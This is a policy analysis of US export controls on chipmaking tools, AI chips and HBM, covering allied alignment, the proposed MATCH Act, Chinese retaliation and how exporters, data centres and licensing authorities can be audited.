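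The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024) lists Japan, the Netherlands, Britain, Germany and most other European countries, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Israel or Singapore. BIS explained that the governments it exempted belong to international control regimes and "have the authority to control key SME [semiconductor manufacturing equipment] items of concern". A government can have that authority without using it. The list includes Iceland and Luxembourg, neither of which is a significant maker of chipmaking tools, so BIS evidently did not check that all 33 countries' tool controls matched its own.

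The second route, through equivalent controls, comes closer to a real test. But it refers to controls on the listed items, which leaves open whether a country must also refuse the same buyers or stop its companies from servicing machines already in China. The Netherlands and Japan are both exempt, yet ChinaTalk found that they still allow servicing that American companies may not provide. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), a bill, the test would instead be whether allied controls and licensing policies have "the same practical effect".

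### Could the model serve chips, memory and servers?

BIS gave HBM no comparable exemption in the same rule, so a Korean producer that wants to sell loose stacks to China needs American permission regardless of Korean law. Yet HBM is probably the best candidate for an exemption, because few companies make it and the American density threshold is easy to copy and check.

If South Korea adopted that threshold, BIS could exempt loose HBM shipped from there. South Korea would also have to cover foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, as the American control does, and refuse broadly the same buyers as the United States. The United States could reasonably ask for monthly figures on approvals and refusals, but it could hardly demand a Korean control on packaged memory while its own control has the same gap.

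AI chips are harder to control than lithography machines, largely because they are easier to move and resell. Toolmakers sell a few hundred of these large machines a year, and their own engineers install them, so the maker usually knows where each one is. A trader can put dozens of H100s on a single pallet and resell them several times. If Taiwan had an equivalent chip control, its officials could refuse a direct sale to China, but they could do much less about a server that an honest buyer in Malaysia later sold to a dishonest one.

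BIS could handle this by exempting only the first shipment. It wrote the tool exemption in its rule for restricted countries as an exclusion from the licence requirement, so an exempt tool can remain subject to American law. With the same drafting, a chip's export from Taiwan would need only a Taiwanese licence, while a later reexport from Malaysia could still need an American one. That would reduce duplicate applications without letting chips reach restricted countries through third countries. It would also keep most of the extraterritorial system, so allied governments might find the offer less attractive than it sounds.

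The EU would be a plausible partner for servers, since its list covers computers that contain the controlled chips. The gap between 4,800 and 6,000 need not prevent an exemption, because BIS could limit it to servers whose chips are on both lists, much as it already decides eligibility item by item under the 2024 licence exception. Licensing policy is the bigger obstacle, because 27 authorities decide applications and a Chinese buyer needs only one of them to agree. BIS could make the exemption depend on a promise that no member state will approve a sale another participant has refused unless that participant consents. This would revive part of CoCom, and member states would probably resist it. SIPRI found that some opposed even the Commission's recent proposals because they feared losing national oversight of exports.

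The model is least useful for rented computing power. A data centre in Frankfurt that rents installed chips to a Chinese company sends no listed item abroad, at least under the reasoning BIS applied to cloud services in 2009. An ally could therefore adopt every American chip threshold and still have no power to limit the service. It would first need a law that covers renting, and BIS would then have to decide whether a different limit, or a different way of counting customers, was close enough to 12 million TPP.

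## Why allied controls differ and how Washington presses for alignment

Chipmaking tools are the best-documented test of whether allies will match American controls. The American, Dutch and Japanese governments have argued for years about which tools China may buy. The stakes are less immediate than with AI chips or high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because a tool sold today only affects how many chips China can make later. But the dispute helps explain why governments with similar worries about China keep different rules. It has also brought Congress close to passing the MATCH Act, which would give the allies a deadline.

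### What the Netherlands and Japan can control

CSIS attributes part of the difference to law, writing that the Dutch and Japanese governments "cannot apply unilateral controls" to items outside the Wassenaar lists. However, both governments imposed such controls in 2023. Japan's trade ministry published a draft order covering 23 types of chipmaking equipment on 31 March, and the order took effect on 23 July. On 8 March, the Dutch trade minister announced a licence requirement for the more advanced immersion lithography machines, which print circuits by shining deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a film of water. The requirement took effect on 1 September.

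Japan amended a ministerial order, and the Netherlands relied on Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which allows national additions to the common list. Neither government waited for a Wassenaar decision or a new act of parliament, so CSIS's claim is wrong as stated.

The 2023 Dutch and Japanese orders require a licence and leave officials to judge each application, and neither singles out China. Washington now wants allies to refuse most applications to export to China as a matter of policy, and to control servicing too. EU law regulates technical assistance mainly where weapons or military uses are involved, so the Dutch government might need new legal grounds to stop ASML's engineers from repairing machines in civilian use.

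CSIS also expects a deal on DUV machines to require a lot of slow legislative work in Japan and the Netherlands. In 2023, Japan took 114 days from draft to entry into force, and the Netherlands took 177 days from announcement. The MATCH Act, as introduced, allows 150 days.

### Revenue and the Korean factories

ASML took 27% of its 2025 revenue from China and about 16% from the United States, according to CSIS. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) puts China's share at 29.1%. With ASML's sales at about €33 billion that year, either share comes to roughly €9 billion. The company expects China's share to fall to about 20% in 2026. The Netherlands would then have less to lose, but China's share would still be larger than the US share was in 2025.

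South Korea's interest is in its companies' factories in China, where Samsung and SK hynix make a large part of their ordinary memory but no HBM. The table uses figures from Korea JoongAng Daily. DRAM is working memory and NAND is storage.

| Factory | Product | Share of the company's output of that product | Investment in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Xi'an | NAND | 40% | 465.4 billion won | up 68% |
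| SK hynix, Wuxi | DRAM | 40% | 581 billion won | up 102% |
| SK hynix, Dalian | NAND | 30% | 440.6 billion won | up 52% |

These factories once had "validated end user" status, a standing American authorisation to import some controlled tools without a licence for each shipment. Washington ended it in 2025, and the companies must now renew their licences every year. CSIS reports that since December 2025 China has also required chip plants to buy at least half their equipment from domestic makers, and that Samsung and SK hynix have one-year waivers to import foreign DUV machines. A plant in Wuxi therefore needs yearly approvals from both Washington and Beijing, which gives the South Korean government good reason to avoid offending either.

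American pressure has not made the companies less dependent on China. Korea JoongAng Daily finds that China's share of their memory production is about the same as before the US restricted tools. SK hynix plans to start production at a second Dalian factory next year, which would raise the site's capacity by half. Reuters reported that both companies had spent two years testing Chinese-made tools for these plants, partly to get around the licensing problem. The companies denied the report and said they had done no testing that broke American rules. If Reuters was right, the annual licences have helped Chinese toolmakers find two demanding customers.

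### Chinese retaliation

Three days after the Dutch government published its lithography order in June 2023, China announced licence requirements for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. The Nexperia case of 2025 did more damage. Nexperia is a Dutch maker of simple chips, many of them for cars, owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, which was on the US Entity List. In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, including Nexperia. The Dutch government then took control of Nexperia's major decisions, partly because of American pressure over the rule, according to CSIS.

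China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Shortages spread through the car industry and shut down Honda facilities in Mexico. In November Washington postponed the ownership rule that had helped cause the dispute, as part of a truce with Beijing, and the Dutch government suspended its own order. By then the Netherlands and its customers had already borne the retaliation.

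Nexperia is imperfect evidence of how China would respond to a new export control. The Dutch government gave poor management as its reason for taking control of the Chinese-owned company, and the takeover probably angered Beijing more than a licence requirement would. But China has since made retaliation easier. According to CSIS, regulations of April 2026 combine China's export controls and anti-sanctions powers in a single framework. CSIS expects Beijing to use them against European manufacturers if Congress acts against Chinese chipmakers.

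### Why allies doubt Washington

A government that accepts these risks needs some confidence that American policy will last. The United States has not substantively updated its own tool controls since December 2024, as ChinaTalk notes, and in January 2026 it eased sales of H200-class chips to China. A Dutch minister who blocked ASML's sales to China could find Nvidia selling to the same customers a year later. CSIS adds that American tariffs and threats against a NATO ally have made cooperation unpopular in allied countries.

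Staff departures, which CSIS describes but does not quantify, may also have left BIS with too few people to negotiate. The MATCH Act would require officials to review the world's chipmaking tools, identify China's advanced plants and negotiate with every supplier country, all within months.

### How the MATCH Act would work

The name stands for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware. The bill that sponsors introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April 2026 has five steps:

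1. Identify the chokepoints. Within 60 days, officials list the tools that China and a few other countries cannot make in volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. They also list the plants in those countries that make advanced chips. Some tools are on the list automatically, including every DUV immersion machine.
2. Negotiate. Officials ask each allied supplier country to refuse exports of the listed tools to China, and to refuse any sales to or servicing at the listed plants. Other controls "having the same practical effect" are acceptable. After 90 days officials brief Congress, and the briefing has to cover possible incentives for allies.
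3. Certify. After 150 days, officials either certify that every supplier country has matched or name the ones that have not. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps".
4. Extend American jurisdiction. BIS must then control the named countries' tools itself, either directly or by restricting the American parts inside them. Any amount of controlled American content is enough, and so is one circuit presumed to come from American equipment.
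5. Withdraw. If an ally later matches, officials may lift the American control on its exports. If the ally then weakens its rules, officials must reimpose the control within 60 days.

The fourth step could be quite simple for ASML. BIS already claims jurisdiction over many foreign-made tools but exempts 33 countries, so it could remove the Netherlands from the exempt list.

The April wording could penalise allies that comply. If any supplier country fails to match American controls, BIS must require a licence for all servicing at the listed plants, regardless of the servicing company's home country. Japan could adopt every control Washington wanted, and Tokyo Electron would still need American licences to service those plants if the Netherlands refused. Officials could then lift the requirement for Japan, but they would not have to.

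The bill generally exempts existing plants owned by companies from outside the restricted countries. This should protect the Korean factories in Xi'an and Wuxi. SK hynix's second Dalian factory probably qualifies too, since construction began years ago, but the bill does not define when a factory counts as existing.

The April bill also covers tools that deposit and etch through-silicon vias, the vertical wires that connect the dies in an HBM stack. The bill does not mention HBM, but restricting these tools would slow China's attempts to make it. It also lists CXMT, the Chinese HBM maker, among the companies it classifies as threats.

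### How the text has softened

Later in April, the bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Baumgartner, offered the House Foreign Affairs Committee a replacement. The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps the five steps but gives officials more time and discretion.

| | Bill of 2 April | Replacement offered later in April |
|---|---|---|
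| Deadline for allies to match | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Licences for tools | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at listed plants | Licence required, policy of denial | Licence required, no set policy |
| Through-silicon-via tools | Named, whatever their performance | Not named, but covered if in one of the listed US entries |
| Plants covered because of who owns or works with them | Those of several named companies, their affiliates and research partners | Those of three chipmakers already under US restrictions, and of Chinese toolmakers |

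The longer deadline matters to the EU because its recent list updates took six or seven months. A 240-day deadline would leave just enough time for another update, while a 150-day deadline would force the Netherlands to act alone.

The servicing change could matter more. If the law sets no policy, one administration could refuse every application to repair a machine in China and the next could approve them all. The replacement also says that it does not direct officials to adopt controls stricter than the allies' own. If BIS started approving ASML's applications, American toolmakers would have a strong argument for the same treatment. Granting it would align the controls by relaxing Washington's own.

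Both House texts of the bill expire after five years, although ChinaTalk describes the bill as setting the controls in stone. Five years is still longer than most recent American chip policies have lasted.

### Where the defence act stands

Congress is adding three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets military policy: the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act (on chip sales to China) and the Chip Security Act (on tracking exported chips). The full House had passed its version of the NDAA by mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared it with the Senate committee's text in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. The House version had no comparable chip provisions, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

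Accounts of the Senate's version differ slightly. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* says the Senate's version already included all three bills in November, while Kasanmascheff describes its chip export ban as a proposed amendment as of 23 November. The difference became less important on 3 December, when Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the bills. Eastland, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reports that his was the last approval needed from congressional leaders.

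The bills were not yet law when Eastland reported this on 4 December. Leaders had yet to publish the final text, both chambers still had to pass the defence act, and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century, so it will probably pass this one. But in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got another chip bill removed from the defence act. The Korea Times reports that this time the White House has contributed provisions to the AI Overwatch Act, and that officials have given technical advice on the MATCH Act without endorsing it.

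Eastland says negotiators softened the servicing ban to a licence requirement, as the House replacement had done. She does not give the deadline for allies. It may be 150 days, which Zhang says the Senate bill set, or eight months.

The Dutch government has fought the bill in public:

- On 18 November Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, relayed its statement that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners.
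- A week later the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his aim was to stop it from passing.
- The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament the next day that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", as Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, reports. He warned that ASML might be unable to do any business in China.
- Early in December the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress and the prime minister, Rob Jetten, sought support from other European countries, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

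China also objected in July, when Congress moved to put the three bills into the defence act (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### The case for pressure

The argument for the MATCH Act depends on four claims: that gaps in allied controls help China, that allies will not close them on their own, that American law can apply to allies' goods, and that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

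There is good evidence that the gaps help China, especially the servicing that ASML and Tokyo Electron may still provide. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that the bill covers companies as well as individual plants because, its supporters say, Chinese companies buy tools for older factories and then move them to advanced ones.

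Critics reply that closing the gaps would achieve little. ASML's Chinese engineers could keep working for someone else, unauthorised suppliers already sell copied parts, and Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the level that advanced chips require, as ChinaTalk reports. This objection is strong for those tools but weaker for lithography, where CSIS estimates that Chinese machines meet only about 1% of the country's needs. Each DUV machine also uses up lasers, which usually come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton, though a Chinese company, RSLaser, might be able to replace them. Some experts think advanced tools would stop working within a year without foreign support, but nobody has tested this.

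The Netherlands and Japan tightened their controls in 2023, and the EU and Britain have added items since. Supporters of the bill say these governments acted only after long American lobbying and still did not restrict servicing. That justifies continued lobbying but is a weaker argument for a deadline in American law. Dutch ministers have now said publicly that they will not give in, so any later concession will be politically harder for them at home.

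American law can probably cover ASML's lithography machines, which the company could hardly build without American parts such as the lasers Cymer makes in California. ChinaTalk discusses the usual counterexample, from 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the order within months.

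ChinaTalk argues that the allies would resist less this time, because Europe saw the pipeline as vital to its energy supply, whereas tool sales mainly affect a few companies' profits. It adds that the Netherlands and Japan already tacitly accept American jurisdiction when it is used to stop smuggling. ASML would therefore most likely obey, but if it did not, Washington would struggle to carry out its threat. Cutting ASML off from American parts would soon hurt American chipmakers, because ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips, and Intel and Micron need them as much as TSMC does.

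The hardest claim to judge is that the gain exceeds the cost. The main gain would be fewer advanced chips and less HBM from Chinese factories. CSIS expects several costs:

- China's two main memory makers would produce less during a global shortage, which could raise prices for American data centres too.
- Beijing would probably retaliate against the Netherlands and other European countries.
- Chinese companies would have more reason to develop their own tools. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made the same argument in October, though his company has an obvious interest in it.

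Supporters answer the last point by noting that China already requires its plants to buy half their equipment at home and would keep developing tools anyway. On retaliation, ChinaTalk suggests that if Congress passed a law, the president could tell Beijing he had no choice. That might protect the United States, but not the Netherlands. ChinaTalk also doubts that one more dispute would do lasting harm to alliances that survived American threats over Greenland. This is plausible, but avoiding lasting harm is a rather low standard.

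ChinaTalk concludes that support for the bill should depend on whether keeping the largest possible lead over China is critical to national security. On the evidence, though, most of the bill's likely gain comes from controlling lithography machines, their parts and their maintenance in plants that make advanced chips. A control limited to these would be easier for the Netherlands and Japan to match, and would put less of their trade at risk. It would have little effect on etching and deposition tools, where China is closest to managing without foreign suppliers. The softened servicing clause would let BIS move towards this narrower control, for example by refusing licences to replace lasers at advanced plants while approving routine repairs elsewhere.

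### Negotiated alternatives

The United States has also asked allies for promises in trade and supply-chain agreements. In a joint statement of August 2025, the EU said it planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones to stop technology from leaking to "destinations of concern", and intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. In return, the United States said it would try to make such exports easier. This is a sensible exchange for AI chips, because European data-centre operators want them and Washington controls the supply. It offers less on chipmaking tools, because the seller is ASML, a Dutch company.

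In October 2025 Malaysia went further, promising in a trade agreement with the United States to align with American export controls and prevent its companies from undermining them. More than a year later, it had still not set up the reporting on data-centre customers that it would need to fulfil this broad promise.

Pax Silica, a declaration the US State Department launched in December 2025, has more members but commits them to less. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Britain were among the first to sign, while the Netherlands attended without signing. The declaration covers supply chains from minerals to data centres and includes a general commitment to protect sensitive technology, but it is not binding and sets no common thresholds or licensing policy. It could still help members withstand retaliation if they agreed to share supplies when China cut one of them off, as China did with Nexperia's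 customers.

| Approach | What allies get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private talks, as in 2023 | Control over their own rules and timing | Slow; left servicing out |
| Trade-deal promises | Easier access to American chips or lower tariffs | Vague, and hard to check |
| Supply-chain group | Possible help if China retaliates | Not binding |
| MATCH Act | American controls lifted if they match | Little protection from retaliation |

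The MATCH Act leaves room for the other approaches, since it begins with negotiation and requires officials to consider incentives. The Senate version emphasizes these more than the House one, according to ChinaTalk. The most useful incentive might be a promise about American policy. The Netherlands would risk less by limiting ASML's servicing if Washington agreed to consult it before easing American chip and tool controls, and to share the cost if China retaliated. Neither House text requires such a promise.

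## Auditing exporters, data centres and licensing authorities

The MATCH Act would require American officials to certify that allies' controls have the same practical effect as their own. To do that properly, they would need to know what exporters in other countries ship, who uses it and which licences those countries grant. No government can currently answer those questions fully, even about its own companies.

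An audit here means a check by someone other than the party being audited, against records that party cannot easily alter. For example, a customs officer audits an exporter by comparing its invoices with the airline's cargo records. A cloud company's statement that it has no large Chinese customers is not an audit, even if a supplier keeps the statement on file.

| What to audit | Main records | Who sees them | What they cannot show |
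|---|---|---|---|
| The shipment | Licences, invoices, air waybills, customs declarations | Exporter, carrier, customs, BIS | Where the goods go after delivery |
| The installed hardware | Serial numbers, installation records, electricity bills | Data-centre operator; inspectors during a visit | Whether the chips stay after the visit, or who uses them |
| The customer | Contracts, ownership records, payments, usage logs | Operator; the supplier sees a part | Who stands behind a shell company, or what the computing is for |
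| The licensing authority | Applications, decisions, reasons, inspection results | The authority and other departments; some legislators | To the public, almost anything about a single licence |

A good result for one of these is weak evidence about the others. For example, a server can arrive where the exporter declared and stay in its rack for years while running workloads for a company that could not legally have bought it.

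### Customer checks and monthly reports

The November 2026 rule leaves much of the checking to suppliers, who must find out how a data-centre operator checks its customers and be able to give BIS the details. According to Holland & Knight, those details must include whether companies or people from restricted countries own or control any of the customers, directly or indirectly. Control is a wider test than ownership, because a Chinese company with 20% of a Singaporean firm's shares might still appoint most of its board.

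The supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use if the operator refuses or is unable to provide this information, even when the reason is a confidentiality agreement with a customer. Katten notes that the supplier can still proceed if it resolves the doubt first. Because of the presumption, BIS does not have to prove what a supplier in Texas knew about a tenant in Johor, and operators have a strong reason to answer.

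It does much less about false answers. An operator that hands over a false customer list has still provided information, and a supplier that wants the sale has little reason to check it. Katten recommends contracts that prohibit resale and use by restricted-country companies and give the supplier rights to audit, suspend and terminate. A supplier that used those rights to compare the customer list with the operator's invoices and bank receipts would be doing something close to an audit, but it would have a financial interest in the result.

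The rule's monthly reports cover a narrower group, the licence-free shipments to American-owned recipients in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The exporter must file by the first business day of the following month, so a report on a delivery made on 31 March 2027 would be due the next day. National Law Review lists the fields:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
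- the ultimate destination and any additional end users
- the control-list entry, down to the paragraph (3A090.a, for example)
- the product name and stock-keeping number
- the total processing performance (TPP)
- the quantity
- the date of the transaction

BIS can add up these reports to estimate how much computing power American companies are installing in each of the five countries. It can also compare the reports with export declarations for goods that leave the United States, but it would need Taiwanese or Malaysian customs records for servers that go straight from Taiwan to Malaysia.

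The monthly report does not include serial numbers. If an exporter reports 1,000 H100s and an inspector in Jakarta later counts 1,000, they may not be the same chips. The report also doesn't show whether the data centre serves Indonesian banks or a Chinese AI developer. Exporters don't have to file monthly reports for shipments to most other countries, including Germany and Japan.

### What an exporter must prove to sell H200s to China

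The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asks for much more evidence when the buyer is in China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) offers case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, at 15,832 and 4,800, is within both limits. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just below the first limit, and Nvidia's B200 exceeds both.

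A laboratory must confirm these figures before each shipment leaves the United States. It also checks the speed of the chip's connections to other chips and the amount of memory in the package. The laboratory must be headquartered and do the testing in the United States, hold no stake in any party to the sale, and gain nothing from the export except its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, for any reason. This arrangement is closer to a true audit than anything in the November rule, though the exporter chooses the laboratory.

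The laboratory may test a sample of its own choosing, and BIS sets no minimum sample size. A handful of chips is enough to establish what a chip model can do, since they all share one design. Finding a few overpowered chips in a large batch takes a larger sample. If 5% of the batch is overpowered, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one such chip (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95). If 1% is overpowered, the laboratory needs about 300 for the same chance.

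The volume cap is harder to check. The rule's summary states the cap in shipments, but the legal text states it in aggregate TPP. Exports to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received for domestic use since the product's launch. For a single model, the two measures give the same limit. If US customers had received 400,000 H200s, up to 200,000 could go to China, with an aggregate TPP of about 3.2 billion. That is more than 260 times what a data centre elsewhere can provide to restricted-country companies without a licence.

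BIS can check the Chinese side of this ratio against export declarations. Sales inside the United States need no such declaration, so BIS has to rely mostly on the seller's own books for the American side. Several companies may also export the same chip in their servers. Each knows only its own sales, so only BIS, which receives all the applications, could add them up.

The remaining conditions concern the buyer. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and customer checks, and list intended remote users from China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify that models trained on them will not go to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. BIS says it will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. But a trained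 model is a set of files that can be copied without leaving a customs record, so it is hard to see how BIS could confirm that a model has not gone to an unauthorised recipient.

### Inspections abroad

BIS calls its physical inspections "end-use checks". Before export, a pre-licence check tests whether the buyer is what the application claims. After export, BIS can order a post-shipment verification, even for goods that needed no licence. Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks* explains that the officer reads the invoices, air waybills and customs declarations, and asks to see the goods or evidence of what became of them.

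BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. The checks covered everything BIS controls, from firearms to aircraft parts, and only 54 took place before export. BIS processes about 30,500 licence applications a year, so officials visit the buyer in advance for roughly one application in 565.

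The sources disagree about how many export control officers are stationed abroad. The findings of a House bill, as reproduced by Congress.wiki, put the number at 11 in 2025. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports a budget request that would raise it from 25 to more than 65. The smaller figure may be older, or it may leave out vacant posts. These officers made about 88% of the 2025 checks, an average of 65 each if there were 25 of them or 147 each if there were 11.

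Other officials make the remaining checks. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined checks on firearms exports. It found that BIS had no guidance to ensure that staff of the International Trade Administration, whose main job is to promote American exports, were qualified and impartial. The same staffing problem could arise with checks on servers in any country where BIS has no officer.

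The Commerce Department's inspector general reports that post-shipment verifications cover less than 1% of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year (Commerce OIG 2026). AI chips are easier to check than most goods, though, because so many of them are in a few large buildings. Two officers making 65 checks a year each could visit all 117 of Malaysia's approved data-centre projects in a year.

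Inspectors could check a random sample instead of counting every chip. If 5% of a large stock were missing, an inspector who asked to see 59 chips picked at random from the manufacturer's list of serial numbers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The list must come from the manufacturer because an operator could leave missing chips off its own. A visit shows only where the chips are that day, so some legislators want chips to report their location. Inspectors working from a list of data centres would also miss any warehouse not on it.

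American officers have no police powers in Malaysia or China. American regulations require foreign recipients to produce their records on request, but recipients can refuse, and their governments can block inspection visits. In China, the commerce ministry arranges the visits. If BIS cannot complete a check, it can restrict trade with the company by putting it on the Unverified List, which removes licence exceptions and requires the company to sign a statement before receiving even goods that need no licence. BIS can do this without finding any wrongdoing, and Diaz Trade Law points out that a lost letter or a change of office can have the same result as diversion. If the host government is preventing the check and it is still incomplete 60 days after the listing, BIS starts proceedings to move the company to the Entity List.

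Host states hold records that BIS lacks. Malaysia has required permits and at least 30 days' notice for exports of high-performance American AI chips since July 2025, according to The Japan Times' *Malaysia controls AI chip exports as U.S. targets China smuggling* (2025). Wong, in *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*, writes that the permits also apply to chips entering the country. The difference matters because auditors cannot tell from export records alone how many chips should be in Malaysia.

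Malaysia's planned disclosure of electricity use would also cover data centres' imports of AI chips, so each figure could be partly checked against the other. An H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 1,000 of them can draw about 10 megawatts. If an operator declares that many but uses only 2 megawatts, the servers might be idle, not yet installed or somewhere else. Customers could not be identified from either figure.

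### Known diversion

Official cases provide a rough minimum for how much hardware has gone astray, although several are still only accusations.

| Country | Case or finding | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Three people associated with the server maker Supermicro | About $2.5 billion of servers | Indictment, March 2026 |
| United States | Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | Guilty pleas, announced December 2025 |
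| Singapore | Three men accused of fraud over servers that went on to Malaysia | About $390 million | Charges, February 2025 |
| South Korea | Trade violations that customs officers found by May 2026 | About $560 million, a third of it involving strategic goods | Customs findings |

Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that intermediary companies in Southeast Asia sent the servers to China. At around $300,000 for a server with eight H100-class chips, $2.5 billion would buy about 67,000 chips, with a combined TPP of about 1 billion. If the allegation is true, this scheme moved several hundred times as much hardware as the small traders in most smuggling stories. It also involved servers from a major American manufacturer, whose sales records investigators could obtain.

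Adding these amounts together would give a misleading total, because the American and Singaporean investigations may overlap, the Korean figure includes goods other than chips, and the Singaporean charges concern false statements to suppliers rather than proven deliveries to China. All the amounts also depend on where investigators looked. Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that his investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle.

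Penalties are a poor guide to the scale of chip diversion because some of the largest concern other products. BIS reported $324 million in civil and criminal penalties for 2025, up from $16 million for 2024. A settlement with Cadence over chip-design software made up $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties for 2025. The largest penalty of 2026, $252 million from Applied Materials, concerned chipmaking equipment.

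Customs statistics can help auditors decide where to look, but they seldom prove anything, because the international customs codes for servers and graphics boards also cover ordinary computers and their parts. Billing records can also suggest a large diversion that did not happen. Nvidia attributed 18% of its revenue in the fiscal year to January 2025 to customers billed in Singapore, yet shipped less than 2% there, because multinational customers use Singapore to centralise their invoices.

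Taiwan's records are potentially the most valuable, since its factories assemble so many of the servers. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of organisations that exporters may supply only with permission. But its trade statistics record only the first country a server is shipped to, so they do not show whether a server sent to Malaysia stays there. To find out, Taiwanese and Malaysian customs would have to compare individual shipments, preferably by serial number.

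### Who checks the licensing authority

A government can also weaken its controls by approving too many exports or by applying its policy unevenly. In the United States, outsiders find this especially hard to detect because the law generally keeps licence applications confidential.

BIS publishes aggregate licensing figures. In 2025 it took an average of 62 days to process an application. It also reported that the previous administration had granted more than 2,100 licences involving Entity List companies, mostly Huawei and SMIC, while the current one had granted 16 in the last three quarters of 2025. That is a fall of more than 90%, even allowing for the previous administration's longer period. However, BIS chose this comparison, and it makes the present leadership look good. Readers also cannot tell from these figures how many companies applied, how much computing power the licences covered,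 or whether two similar applicants got the same answer.

Congress sees more, because a law of August 2025 requires BIS to report every year on licence applications and end-use checks involving companies on the Entity List or the Military End User List (Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*, 2025). Two congressional committees receive details of each application and the results of the checks, with protection for confidential business information, according to the summary on Congress.wiki. The reports would apparently omit a licence to sell H200s to a Chinese company on neither list. The committees can also learn of a decision up to a year after it is made, when the chips may already be running.

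The AI Overwatch Act would fill both gaps. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026 would require BIS to notify Congress before licensing advanced chips for China and certain other countries. Congress would then have 30 days to block the licence by joint resolution, much as it can with arms sales. The version in the final defence act may differ.

Congress would rarely be able to block a sale, because the president can veto its resolution and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. Up to 2025, Congress had never stopped an arms sale with such a resolution. The notification would probably matter more than the vote. A committee that received the quantity, the buyer and BIS's reasons before shipment could compare applications and question officials while they could still change their minds. It might also delay routine sales for political reasons,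 and the 30 days would add about 50% to BIS's average processing time.

Inspectors general and GAO can examine files without having to take a position on a particular sale. Commerce OIG's June 2026 audit assessed whether BIS carried out its checks in China and Hong Kong on time and took the required steps against potential violators. A month earlier, Commerce OIG (2026) reviewed how BIS detected violations of the controls on Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Such audits test whether an agency follows its own procedures, and the Russia and Belarus review appeared more than two years after the period it covered. They are therefore better at correcting an agency than at stopping a bad licence.

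Employees often learn of violations before any auditor does. A Senate bill of April 2025, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, proposed paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that BIS collects as a result of their information. For a penalty the size of Cadence's, the reward would be $9.5 million to $28.5 million, which could persuade an engineer at a large company to report a violation even if it ended their career. But a whistleblower at a small trading firm would get nothing if the firm closed before paying a fine. A fixed minimum reward, paid from other penalties, would help in such cases. An official who reported that BIS had approved an improper licence would also get nothing unless BIS fined a company or an individual for breaking the rules, so such officials depend on ordinary whistleblower protection.

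BIS could make its licensing easier for outsiders to check by publishing quarterly totals of the TPP it approved and refused for each country. Because only two or three companies sell H200-class chips, they might work out one another's sales from these figures. Publishing the figures six months late and in broad ranges would reduce that risk while still showing whether approvals for China were growing.

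### Could allies accept one another's audits?

The U.S. Code section *Annual report to Congress* requires the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to review each year how consistent other countries' export controls are with American ones. The BIS *FY 2025 Annual Report* says that allied controls are still not aligned in some areas, particularly on chipmaking equipment and components. BIS can compare published rules on its own, but to compare results it would need allies' licensing decisions and inspection reports, and would have to trust them.

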